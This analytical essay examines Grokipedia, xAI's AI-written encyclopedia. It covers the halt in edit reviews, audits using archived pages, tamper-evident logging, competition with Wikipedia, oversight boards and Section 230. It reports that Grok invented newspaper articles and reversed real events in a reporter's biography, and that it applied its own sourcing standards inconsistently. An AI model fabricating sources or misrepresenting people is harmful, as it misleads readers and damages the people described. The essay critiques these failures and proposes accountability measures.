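About 97 percent of the suggestions were tagged as factual updates, so spam had not overwhelmed the system either. Before the halt, Grok had approved or implemented 76.5 percent of these updates. Grok's two automated accounts had made 57.8 percent of all suggestions in the sample. That is lower than the Tow Center's figure, probably because the sample also covers the early weeks, when people made most of the suggestions, and the months after the accounts stopped submitting. They stopped in stages between March and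 mid-April, so the shutdown seems to have begun inside the system before it affected readers.

By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision. People were still submitting about 216 a week, which would add up to about 3,200 between the halt and the audit's publication. If both figures cover the same pages, roughly three-quarters of the backlog was already waiting when Grok stopped. The median could still be three minutes, because 10,000 neglected suggestions would be less than 5 percent of the total.

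Some contributors noticed the stalled reviews well before the researchers did. In mid-June one complained that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days, and said an xAI employee had acknowledged the complaint but couldn't tell him what was happening. A planned rebuild, a spending cut or the departure of one important engineer could all have looked the same to outsiders.

The halt most affected 13 people who had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, or 42.6 percent of all those submitted by humans. The busiest had proposed more than 8,000 corrections to some 4,000 articles. This group was the closest thing Grokipedia had to Wikipedia's regular volunteers. But when a Wikipedia volunteer gives up, another can take over, whereas none of these 13 could correct an article once Grok had stopped reviewing suggestions.

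### What 480 unchanged pages can prove

xAI could have kept changing articles without using the frozen queue, so DiResta and Robertson checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages run by the non-profit Internet Archive. They found about 480 articles with copies from both before and after 24 April, and none showed any change in the main text.

Suppose those 480 had been a random sample, and that a share *p* of all Grokipedia articles had changed. Each page would then have a probability of 1 − *p* of looking unchanged, and the probability that all 480 would look unchanged is:

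(1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.0062, or 0.62 percent. If more articles than that had changed, a random sample of 480 would have contained at least one of them more than 95 percent of the time. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true share was below roughly 0.6 percent. When a sample contains no changed articles, dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same limit, in this case 3/480.

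| Share of articles changed | Number out of 6 million | Chance that 480 random pages all look unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 6,000 | 62 percent |
| 0.62 percent | About 37,000 | 5 percent |
| 1 percent | 60,000 | 0.8 percent |

Tens of thousands of articles could have changed even if the archived pages were a random sample, which they are not. The Wayback Machine mostly holds pages that its software found by following links or that somebody asked it to save, so it favours articles that people had already linked to or cared about. The comparison also needed copies from before and after 24 April, which excluded every article the archive had captured only once.

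The evidence could be stronger or weaker than the calculation suggests. If Grok had still been doing routine updates, it would probably have updated prominent articles first. The archived sample should have been good at detecting those updates, but bad at detecting changes to obscure articles. The dates of the copies also matter, since a second copy from early May can't show a change made in July.

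The other evidence makes a general freeze very likely, because almost any active updating would have added SpaceX's share sale to SpaceX's own article. A few deliberate changes are much harder to rule out. If xAI had altered 50 articles, a random sample of 480 would have had only about a 0.4 percent chance of including one of them. To detect that kind of interference, someone has to save copies of the articles most likely to be targeted, or monitor all six million.

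### What resumed in September

Grok began working through the encyclopedia again at the end of September 2026. The Turkish technology site CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Монахова wrote in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, a Russian news report of 30 September, that the articles Grok had already checked included those on Barack Obama and Musk.

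The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) published the first outside look at the results in *Slopopedia lurches back*. Felapton found that the encyclopedia now recorded the deaths of people who had died since April, such as the actor Sam Neill, and listed Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of mayor of Greater Manchester, but that less prominent pages still had many errors.

A month later Adair found that articles were often out of date, and judged the log less transparent than Wikipedia's. One blogger and one journalist can't establish how well the whole site works. Nobody seems to have repeated the August audit, so it isn't clear whether Grok has processed the 13,002 waiting suggestions, or how long it now takes to process a new one.

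### How Charlie Savage got a falsehood removed

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found his Grokipedia article in January 2026. The basic biography was accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's. But when Savage checked the claims in the section on controversies one at a time, he found that several of the newspaper articles it described did not exist (*Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*).

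Some of the fabrications reversed real events. In August 2020 Savage criticised errors in a National Review series by Andrew McCarthy about Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer who had just pleaded guilty to making a false statement. McCarthy corrected the main error and wrote that Savage was "quite right to call me on it". In Grokipedia's version, McCarthy had accused Savage of misleading readers, and the footnote led to the piece in which McCarthy had conceded the point.

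Savage thinks Grok was instructed to include conservative criticism and made some up where it couldn't find enough. That would fit the result, but he had no special access to the instructions.

An experienced Wikipedia editor, who used the name Virginia Belmont, then offered to try to correct the article. She had already submitted more than 100 suggestions to Grokipedia out of curiosity. Her two attempts, as Savage reports them, went like this:

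| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | Read Savage's blog post, confirm that it is accurate and correct the errors | Delete the accusation that he had quoted selectively |
| Evidence | The blog post | The blog post and a Justice Department press release |
| Grok's opinion of the blog post | Self-published, and perhaps motivated by a wish to counter criticism | Reliable, because it came from the article's subject |
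| Decision | Rejected | Accepted |

Savage considered the first refusal reasonable as a general policy. Many human editors would also ask for a specific change and an independent source. The press release helped because it showed that Clinesmith's plea agreement didn't exist when Savage supposedly misquoted it.

But Grok requested proof that something had never happened, which is hard to find because newspapers don't list the articles they didn't run. Savage avoided this problem only because Grok had invented an impossible date. On Wikipedia, whoever wants to keep a disputed claim has to provide the source. If Grok had followed that rule, it could have checked its own footnote, found that the source didn't support the passage, and deleted the passage.

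Grok was also inconsistent in questioning a self-published source, because Grokipedia's own articles rely on them. Almost a quarter of the citations in its article about the Prospect writer were to his own website, and he thought Grokipedia seemed to prefer such material to mainstream news. Grok can therefore reject a correction for citing the same kind of source that the article uses.

Belmont's attempts aren't a clean test of whether rewording a request changes Grok's decision, though they are sometimes the only evidence people cite for it. She narrowed the request and added a source at the same time, and Grok might have answered the first request differently if she had sent it again. A better test would start with about 200 confirmed errors, each with one good source. Researchers would randomly assign half the errors to a vague request and half to a precise one, and every request would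 cite the source for its error. They couldn't try both wordings on one error, because an accepted request would remove it. If Grok fixed far more errors in the precise group, the wording would be the likely reason.

Savage continued alone and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. An appeal to the model can therefore work, but this one took a professional reporter who knew the events in detail, a volunteer who knew how Grokipedia handled suggestions, and a government document that happened to show the right date. Someone whose life is less well documented might not find such a document. Six weeks after Savage described his success, Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia, so anyone who had obtained a correction would have needed to check whether it was still there.

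### Nine approvals that became rejections

That rewrite also changed the log. In the week of the launch, users suggested ten edits to the article on the British actress Prunella Scales. The Tow Center's copy of the log lists all ten as approved. When DiResta and Robertson looked at the live site in 2026, nine of the ten appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to contain the changes. They found many other suggestions whose status had switched in the same way.

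The cause looks like a software fault. The system links each suggestion to the passage that the reader selected. Once Grok had rewritten the passage, the system couldn't find it, so it marked the suggestion as rejected and added the message "Highlighted section not found".

An accidental change still damages the record. The contributor who wrote to correct a date now sees her correction marked as rejected, although Grok accepted it. A researcher who calculates Grok's acceptance rate from the current log will probably get too low a number. The 76.5 percent in the August audit may also be too low, if it was calculated from the log after the rewrite.

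People discovered the fault only because the Tow Center had copied the stream before it disappeared. When the Soviet state wanted the old Beria pages removed, it had to ask the people who had them to cut them out. Grokipedia's readers have no copies of their own, so they depend on someone having saved one and on xAI not disputing that it is genuine.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such changes easy to detect. A hash function turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to produce a second text with the same hash, so a hash can serve as a short fingerprint of the original.

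The log links its entries by including each fingerprint in the next entry:

1. Grok makes a decision. The system writes an entry with the suggestion, the decision, the time and a fingerprint of the article's new text.
2. The system adds the fingerprint of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a fingerprint for the whole of the new entry, which will go into the one after that.
4. At regular intervals the company publishes the latest fingerprint with a digital signature, and outsiders save it.

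In symbols, if *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry *n* is:

fingerprint *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate all the later fingerprints, and the last one will no longer match the one that outsiders saved.

The table shows how this would work, using the ten Scales edits as the first ten entries in a log. The first edit is assumed to be the one that kept its status, and the four-character fingerprints are invented.

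| Entry | Decision as first recorded | Original fingerprint | Decision after the rewrite | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | 7c1e | Approved | 7c1e |
| 2 | Approved | a904 | Rejected | 3fd2 |
| 3 | Approved | 51bb | Rejected | e80a |
| 4 to 9 | Approved | … | Rejected | … |
| 10 | Approved | d2f7 | Rejected | 096c |

Someone who had saved only the last fingerprint, d2f7, would see 096c on the live site and know that the history had changed, but not how. To find that out, she would need a full copy of the log, which she could use to find entry 2 and then the other eight. Because the company had signed d2f7, it couldn't claim that she had made up the old record.

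The company can still add information to a log of this kind. After the March rewrite, the system could have added an eleventh entry to record that it could no longer find the passages the old suggestions referred to. Readers would then have seen both that Grok had approved the edits in October and that the links between those edits and the text had broken in March.

The fingerprints have to be kept where the company can't change them. If xAI held the only copy, it could change an entry, recalculate the fingerprints and present a consistent new history. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American company Bellcore, proposed linking documents in this way in 1991. Their firm, Surety, later printed a fingerprint every week among the small advertisements in The New York Times. Surety could not have rewritten its records unnoticed without altering copies of the newspaper in libraries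 all over the world.

A single chain with millions of entries is slow to check, so larger logs arrange the fingerprints in a tree. The system combines them in pairs, takes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left at the top. With six million entries, the tree has about 23 levels, so a reader can confirm that an entry belongs to the log by checking about 23 fingerprints. Web browsers already use public logs built like this to catch forged certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity.

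Storing the fingerprints would also be practical. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so one for every Grokipedia article would total 192 megabytes, and a university library could save a complete set every day.

### What such a log can't do

A tamper-evident log can prove what the company published and when, but somebody still has to find out whether it was true. Such a log would have preserved both the newspaper articles that Grok invented about Savage and the corrections.

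The company could also change an article without recording it in the log, and the log's fingerprints would still be consistent. Each entry therefore needs a fingerprint of the article's text. A reader, or a program working for a library, can then take the fingerprint of the page on the website and compare it with the article's latest one in the log. If they differ, the company has changed the text without recording it. With this check, outsiders could have tested every article during the 2026 halt, instead of only the 480 that the Wayback Machine happened to hold.

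A dishonest company could show one log to researchers and another to everyone else, and each log would be consistent on its own. To catch this, several organisations need to independently save the signed fingerprints they receive and compare them with one another.

Some entries will also contain material that nobody should publish, such as a private address or a libel in a suggested edit. The system can store the wording of each suggestion separately and put a fingerprint of it in the entry. The company can then delete the wording but keep the entry, with its date and the reason for the deletion.

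Logging decisions doesn't ensure that anyone answers readers' suggestions. Grokipedia's log could have been complete and accurate after 24 April, because Grok was making no decisions to record. A published daily count of waiting suggestions, with the age of the oldest, would have revealed within days that reviews had stopped, though the company could still have ignored the suggestions. Savage got his corrections in February because the review system was running. In May, the same requests would have joined the queue.

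### What an AI encyclopedia has to record

Wikipedia's page histories don't show what an editor had read or why she chose one book over another. This is tolerable because other people can ask her on the discussion page, and because her habits affect only the articles she works on. Grok's instructions can affect millions of articles at once, and a reader can't usefully ask Grok what they are. An AI encyclopedia therefore has to record more than Wikipedia does about how it produced each change.

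| What to record | What outsiders could find out |
|---|---|
| The version of the model that wrote the text, and of the one that reviewed it | Whether coverage changed when the company changed models |
| The full instructions given to each | Whether a new instruction preceded a new slant |
| The searches, and every page retrieved, including those the article doesn't cite | Whether the model saw contrary evidence and left it out |
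| A saved copy or fingerprint of each source | Whether the source supported the claim at the time |
| What prompted the change, such as a reader, a news story or a mass rewrite | Which other articles changed for the same reason |
| The settings that control variation in the model's output | Whether somebody could repeat the result |

The list of retrieved pages would have been particularly useful in Savage's case. Grok cited McCarthy's real reply, and the list would have shown whether it had retrieved the full text. If it had, Grok had the correct account and reversed it. If it had retrieved only a headline, or nothing, it more likely filled in the rest from memory. These faults need different fixes, and the finished article doesn't show which one occurred.

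For an investigator, Grok's explanations of its decisions are a poor substitute for the instructions and sources, because a model can write a convincing reason for a decision without that reason having caused it. In response to Belmont, Grok treated Savage's authorship of the blog post first as a weakness and then as a strength. The explanations are still worth keeping because they reveal contradictions like this one.

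Even with a complete record, rerunning an old task may not reproduce the old text exactly, because search results change and the company may have retired the model. But such records would make it much easier to run the experiment that separates the effects of instructions, training and sources. Researchers could also use them to find every article that Grok rewrote under one instruction and read those articles together.

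xAI might object that publishing its instructions would help competitors, or help people trick Grok into accepting false edits. The second concern is reasonable, given that people already try to bias the articles. The company could publish a fingerprint of the instructions instead. It should add some random characters before calculating it, so that nobody can test guesses at the wording, and keep those characters for later. Outsiders would then know the date of every change to the instructions, including whether one came just before the rewrite on 14 March. If an auditor later obtained the instructions and the random characters, she could confirm that they were the ones xAI had used at the time. xAI would still have to agree to hand them over, or somebody would have to be able to make it.

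## Does competition discipline the publisher?

Readers have abandoned encyclopedias, but usually for something cheaper, larger or easier to access, and sometimes for something less expert. This weakens the case that competition disciplines publishers, which assumes that readers will leave a bad encyclopedia for a better one.

### How print *Britannica* and *Encarta* lost their readers

Most of the decline of the printed *Britannica*, which people often blame on Wikipedia, happened before Wikipedia began in 2001. American sales fell from a peak of about 120,000 sets in 1990 to about 40,000 in 1996. During those years families started buying home computers, many of which came with an encyclopedia on CD-ROM. *Encarta* cost about $100 in a shop and was free with some new PCs, while a set of *Britannica* cost well over $1,000.

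Price explains most of the switch. The computer probably explains much of the rest, since parents who wanted to help their children at school could now spend the money on a machine that did other things too. Neither breadth nor quality explains it, because *Britannica* was the larger work and had more expert contributors. By the time the company stopped printing in 2012, Wikipedia had ended any hope of a revival.

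*Encarta*'s own decline is better evidence about breadth, because Microsoft had already made it cheap. From 2005 people could read its articles free through Microsoft's search engine, yet it still lost to Wikipedia. The web-measurement firm Hitwise estimated that in January 2009 Wikipedia received about 97 percent of American visits to online encyclopedias and *Encarta* little more than 1 percent. Microsoft closed *Encarta* that year. Its fullest English edition had about 62,000 articles, while the English Wikipedia had more than 2.7 million, so someone looking up a village or a minor actor would often have found nothing in *Encarta*.

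Accuracy probably wasn't what drew readers to Wikipedia. *Nature* had found slightly more errors in its science articles than in *Britannica*'s, which suggests that readers cared more about other things once an encyclopedia was accurate enough. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), who once chaired the Wikimedia Foundation's board, thinks Wikipedia also beat *Britannica* because the people behind it understood that distribution had changed. Search engines listed Wikipedia near the top, and many of its readers never consciously chose an encyclopedia.

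Grokipedia is free and has nearly as many articles as the English Wikipedia, so it has already matched the two advantages that defeated *Encarta*. But it cannot reach readers as easily as Wikipedia does.

### Grokipedia's rise and fall in Google

The site received more than 460,000 American visits on 28 October 2025, the day after its launch, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Within two weeks, daily visits had settled at about 35,000.

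Google then began sending readers to Grokipedia, but this traffic soon fell. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, reports estimates of more than 1.16 million search visits a month in February 2026 and fewer than 210,000 by April. Another case study put the January peak at about 3.2 million, so the exact size of the peak is uncertain, but both sources describe a steep fall. By mid-February, Wikipedia ranked above Grokipedia in searches for Grokipedia's own name. Grokipedia's search traffic later recovered, then dropped sharply again between August and September, around the time of a Google anti-spam update.

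DiResta and Robertson cite Similarweb's estimate that Grokipedia received 6.7 million visits by all routes, not only search, in June 2026, making it the 11,022nd most visited website in the world. They also cite the site's own counter, which showed more than 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama. Automated programs probably account for most of those views, because at June's rate the whole encyclopedia would have received only about 60 million visits in the nine months since its launch.

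The large swings in search traffic seem to reflect Google's decisions more than readers' judgements. Google may well have demoted the pages because they were poor, which would be a kind of quality control. But Google doesn't explain its treatment of individual sites, and its Gemini chatbot competes with Grok. Supporters of the rivalry view should be uneasy about depending on one competitor to discipline another.

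The five-month halt in editing was an accidental test of whether readers punish neglect. Search visits had already collapsed before 24 April, so the halt can't have caused that fall. Two months into the halt, the site still had 6.7 million visits and people were still submitting corrections. Some readers may have left, but the loss didn't make xAI restart the system quickly. According to DiResta and Robertson, Musk had not posted about Grokipedia since February. Editing resumed about eight weeks after their audit, so bad publicity may have helped, though xAI could equally have been preparing version 0.3 all along.

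### Encyclopedias inside chatbot answers

Grokipedia does much better with chatbots than with search engines. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias in early March using data from the search-statistics firm Ahrefs.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated monthly page views from search | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion | 1 to 1,615 |
| Citations in AI answers | 356,200 | 24,914,778 | 1 to 70 |

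Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was therefore about 23 times as prominent in AI answers as in search traffic. Most of its citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The counts come from a database of test questions, so they measure how often the tools cited each site in that sample. The number of people who saw such answers could be very different.

In January 2026 The Verge reported that several AI tools used Grokipedia mainly for obscure or highly specific questions. Users are least likely to recognize a wrong answer to these questions, and they have the fewest other sources to check it against.

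A chatbot also comes between the reader and the encyclopedia. It chooses sources and combines them into one answer in its own style, so an error from Grokipedia looks like the rest of the text. The answer may include a link, but Henner cites Stanford research in which people clicked through from chatbots only 0.33 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent from Google Search. Someone who later discovers the error will probably blame the chatbot, and can't decide to stop using Grokipedia without knowing it was the source.

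Musk's supporters could reply that chatbot companies are customers too, and better judges than the public, because they can test thousands of answers and drop a source that keeps failing. These companies can change what people see very quickly. Semrush found that ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia and Reddit fell sharply in mid-September 2025, although they remained its two most-cited sites. A change in readers' opinions would not explain such a sudden drop. But chatbot companies also care about costs, licensing and their own rivals, and they don't have to explain why they drop or keep a source.

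One of them is xAI. According to Ahrefs, SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that 117 million people use Grok's features every month. If xAI answered those people's questions from Grokipedia, it could reach far more readers than visit the site, however Google ranked the articles.

### Leaving with the text

An encyclopedia's contributors can also resist its owner by copying the whole work and continuing it elsewhere. This right to fork depends on the licence. In 2002 many of the volunteers on the young Spanish Wikipedia left to start *Enciclopedia Libre* because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Wikipedia never did, and their departure is probably part of the reason. The Spanish Wikipedia later overtook the fork.

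That result is fairly typical. Citizendium began as a fork of the English Wikipedia in 2006 and gave up the copied text the next year, and WikiPilipinas, a fork on Philippine subjects, is no longer active. A fork starts with the articles but without the name, the search ranking or most of the people. Governments that promote a fork can supply some of these, as the Russian case showed. For ordinary volunteers, the right to fork is most useful as a threat, when an owner does something bad enough that a large group would leave together.

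xAI's own terms, which cover the articles that Grok didn't adapt from Wikipedia, are called the X Community License. The table compares them with Wikipedia's licence, using the wording xAI published for its Grok 2 model.

| | Creative Commons (Wikipedia, and Grokipedia's adapted articles) | X Community License (Grokipedia's other articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and altering for research or non-commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
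| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed only within xAI's acceptable-use policy |
| Main conditions | Credit the source and release the result on the same terms | Follow xAI's terms |
| Who can tighten the rules on text already published | Nobody | Possibly xAI, which writes the policy |

A Wikipedia volunteer who leaves can take a copy of every article, the public histories, the discussion pages and the software that runs the site. The person who made more than 8,000 suggestions to Grokipedia could copy the articles, subject to restrictions on their use, but not Grok or its instructions. Those restrictions may be weaker than they look, because American courts have refused copyright to works with no human author. xAI might then have to rely on the site's terms of service.

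The licences also favour Grokipedia over Wikipedia. Grok can adapt Wikipedia's articles, but Wikipedia can't copy Grokipedia articles published under xAI's terms, because it accepts only text that anyone may reuse commercially.

AI could make forking a more serious threat. The hard part was always finding enough people to maintain the copy, and a language model can now do much of that work, as Grokipedia shows. If all of Grokipedia's text were under a Creative Commons licence, another company or a university could copy it, use a different model to edit it and publish the model's instructions. xAI would then have a competitor with the same articles and better safeguards. Under the present terms, a commercial rival would have to comply with a policy that xAI wrote.

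### Can Grokipedia replace the encyclopedia it copies?

More than half of Grokipedia's launch articles were openly taken from Wikipedia. If Grokipedia forced Wikipedia to close, somebody else would have to find the sources, notice the hoaxes and argue over the wording. Grok can do some of this from news reports, as it did when it added the year's deaths. It would have more trouble with a medieval abbey or a minor painter, for which a volunteer's article may be the only good summary online.

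Wikipedia is losing readers, but Grokipedia is far too small to be the main cause. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* cites the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that human page views were 8 percent lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

The effect of Google's AI summaries is easier to isolate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German articles on the same subjects. Average search visits to the English ones fell by 15.7 percent after the change, and visits to the German ones by 10.8 percent. If English traffic had followed the German pattern, it would have been higher:

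(1 − 0.157) ÷ (1 − 0.108) ≈ 0.945

English Wikipedia articles received about 5.5 percent fewer search visits than expected. The comparison with the French edition gives 4.8 percent. The loss is roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers may have been considerably larger. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

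The longer trend is less certain. Henner puts page views for all Wikimedia projects at 194 billion in 2016 and 177 billion in 2025, a fall of 9 percent. A Wikimedia Foundation table instead shows a rise, from 16 billion a month in the year to June 2016 to 18 billion in the year to June 2025, though the latter was down from 19.4 billion the year before. The two sources closely agree for 2016 but differ for recent years, and bots posing as people are a likely explanation. Pew Research Center says bots that Wikipedia could identify produced more than 88 billion views in 2025.

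The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 called the decline "a structural shift" rather than a passing problem (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). According to The Signpost (2026), one of its targets is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December.

Fewer visits may eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors, as the foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. By Henner's figures, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37 percent. Registrations were falling long before chatbots became popular, and Henner believes the articles are better than ever. But open editing resists capture only where several independent people watch an article, which is harder with fewer newcomers.

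Wikipedia could decline without losing readers to a better encyclopedia. Readers would instead see material from Wikipedia and Grokipedia in answers that a third company wrote.

### What a weak rival can still do

The best argument for Grokipedia is that it can help improve Wikipedia without attracting many readers itself. Even a bad encyclopedia can contain something a good one left out, and only one Wikipedia volunteer needs to notice. She can use the Grokipedia article as a list of leads and check the original sources herself. Wikipedia's volunteers have ruled against Grokipedia as a source, but they can still use a newspaper article they found through it.

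Grokipedia's biography of Adair included criticism of his work that Wikipedia's lacked. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rule kept him from adding it himself, and no volunteer had added it by the time he wrote about the omission, a year after Grokipedia's launch. This suggests that a rival doesn't help unless people regularly compare the two, though one biography is poor evidence about seven million articles.

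Readers can also use Wikipedia to check Grokipedia. NBC News could point out what was missing from Grokipedia's article on Musk partly because Wikipedia's article included it.

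## Can outside boards or the law bind a private company?

Readers and rivals have put little pressure on xAI, so any lasting limit on Musk would probably have to come from a board he can't dismiss or from the law. Boards have restrained the owners of newspapers and social networks for years at a time, but the most durable of these boards owns the company it protects. Courts and regulators can act against a company even while its owner keeps control, though mostly when its text harms a particular person or firm.

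### Three boards

The Scott Trust owns *The Guardian*, a British newspaper. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, a condition of the purchase was that *The Times* have independent directors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review the company's decisions about users' posts.

| | Scott Trust | *Times* independent directors | Meta's Oversight Board |
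|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The existing board | The newspapers' company, which had to have six | Meta helped choose the first members; the board and its trustees choose new ones |
| What can they veto? | Any major decision, since the trust is the owner | The appointment or dismissal of an editor; they also settled disputes between editors and management | Meta's decisions on individual posts, but not its policies |
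| Who pays? | The trust's own investments and the newspaper's income | The company | Meta, through a separate trust |
| Can the owner dissolve it? | It has no owner above it | Yes, once a minister agreed | Meta can stop adding money |

### The Scott Trust sells a newspaper

The Scott family owned *The Guardian* until 1936, when John Scott gave his shares to a trust. The Scott Trust's annual report (2025) says the trust's purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence "in perpetuity". The trust is the only shareholder of the company that publishes the paper, and it owns an endowment fund to support the paper. The Scott Trust's *Governance Framework* (2025) quotes a former editor, C. P. Scott, who wanted the editor and the business manager to march together, with the editor "just an inch or two in advance".

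The Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2018) lists 12 board members: the chair, the editor-in-chief, the chief executive, a *Guardian* journalist, a member of the Scott family and seven independent directors. The board chooses its own members, according to a Wikipedia article copied on Surf Wiki.

In 2024 the publisher proposed selling its Sunday paper, *The Observer*, to Tortoise Media, a much younger news company. Journalists at both papers went on strike. Press Gazette's *Scott Trust appoints 13th member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision* reports that the sale needed approval from three-quarters of the trust's 12 directors, so four could have blocked it. The sale went ahead in December, and the company took a stake in the buyer.

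The trust could reasonably say that its main duty was to *The Guardian*, and that selling *The Observer* didn't breach that duty. But the strikers had nobody else to appeal to. A board with no owner above it doesn't have to take orders from a proprietor, but it can still overrule the staff.

The Scott family gave up control of the paper under this arrangement, and Musk would have to do the same. He could keep xAI and give only Grokipedia to a trust, with enough money to run it. But if the trust then used Grok to write the articles, Musk's company would still be training the model that produced them.

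### Murdoch's promises

Murdoch already owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World* in 1981, when the government let him buy two more national papers on conditions. UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022) says the conditions covered the number and power of the independent directors, and editors' control over their journalists and over political opinion in each paper. Under the text published by the UK government, disputes between an editor and the company's directors went to the independent directors, whose decision was "final and binding".

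The first serious test came about a year later, in March 1982, when Murdoch demanded the resignation of Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*. The independent directors could have refused to approve a dismissal, but Evans resigned about a week later, so Murdoch never had to ask them. A veto over dismissals doesn't help an editor whose owner can make the job unbearable. The directors did sometimes use their power. In 2013 they withheld approval of the company's chosen editors for both papers, who spent months as "acting" editors.

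In 2019 the government accepted new undertakings in place of the original conditions. The culture department said the original conditions "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities" (DCMS, 2019). In February 2021 Murdoch's British company, News UK, asked the government to release it from the undertakings entirely.

The independent directors didn't object. In *Letters from Editors and INDs*, Likierman wrote on their behalf that the undertakings were "no longer relevant" because technology had changed the newspaper business so much. The directors still thought editorial independence was crucial, but preferred to protect it through the editors' contracts. According to the UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022), nobody responded when the minister announced that she intended to agree to the release, which followed in February 2022.

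News UK no longer had to keep the six directors. Press Gazette reports that it proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor and mediate disputes about independence. Unlike the old directors, a mediator can't impose a decision. An editor can enforce her own contract, but readers can't, and she may prefer a quiet payoff to suing her employer.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are generally not binding, but Meta must reply to them within 60 days, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and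 that Meta implemented about 75 percent of them. That share is respectable, but it counts a clearer error message the same as a change Meta would dislike.

The board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't leave it open-ended, because its rules contained no such penalty. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and the company accepted the ruling and set the suspension at two years.

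Meta's Oversight Board could criticise how the company ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, but had no power to stop it. A similar board for Grokipedia could order xAI to correct an article about a senator, but the company could still reword the instructions behind every other article.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back, but it can decide not to add more. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board going through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts the amount at $13 million, which is less than half the annual minimum promised in 2024, although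 the trust may still have had money left from that commitment.

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that, according to its sources, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. One possibility was that the trust would set up a body to do similar work for other platforms. Members may hesitate to rule against Meta when they know it could stop funding the board. The University of Chicago had a similar conflict of interest because it earned royalties from *Britannica* and could also challenge its standards.

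### Whose words are they?

A newspaper can be liable for a false statement it prints about somebody, even if a freelancer wrote it. But under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a website doesn't count as the "publisher or speaker" of information from someone else, such as its users, as Reason explains. Fortune (2025) reports that AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts in 1997 and that Facebook used the same defence against a terrorism-related lawsuit in 2020.

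If a volunteer libels someone on Wikipedia, the victim can sue the volunteer but usually not the Wikimedia Foundation, because Section 230 protects a site from liability for content from another "information content provider". The protection applies only to others' content, and anyone partly responsible for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it. A model generates Grokipedia's articles, so there is no volunteer to sue, and the dispute is whether a company has created what its model generates.

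Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think it does not cover AI chatbots. Reason gives Cox's view, and Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* reports that Wyden says chatbots like Grok are not protected. The legal scholar Jess Miers has argued the opposite. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* quotes her view that a model's output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", so the users should be responsible.

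Miers's argument is strongest when a user tricks a chatbot into saying something libellous. It is much weaker for Grokipedia, because xAI decides to publish an article before any reader asks for one. Section 230 might still protect xAI for republishing a sentence that Grok copied from Wikipedia, because somebody else wrote it. A false claim that a reader suggested and Grok reworded is harder to classify, because the claim came from the reader but the wording came from Grok.

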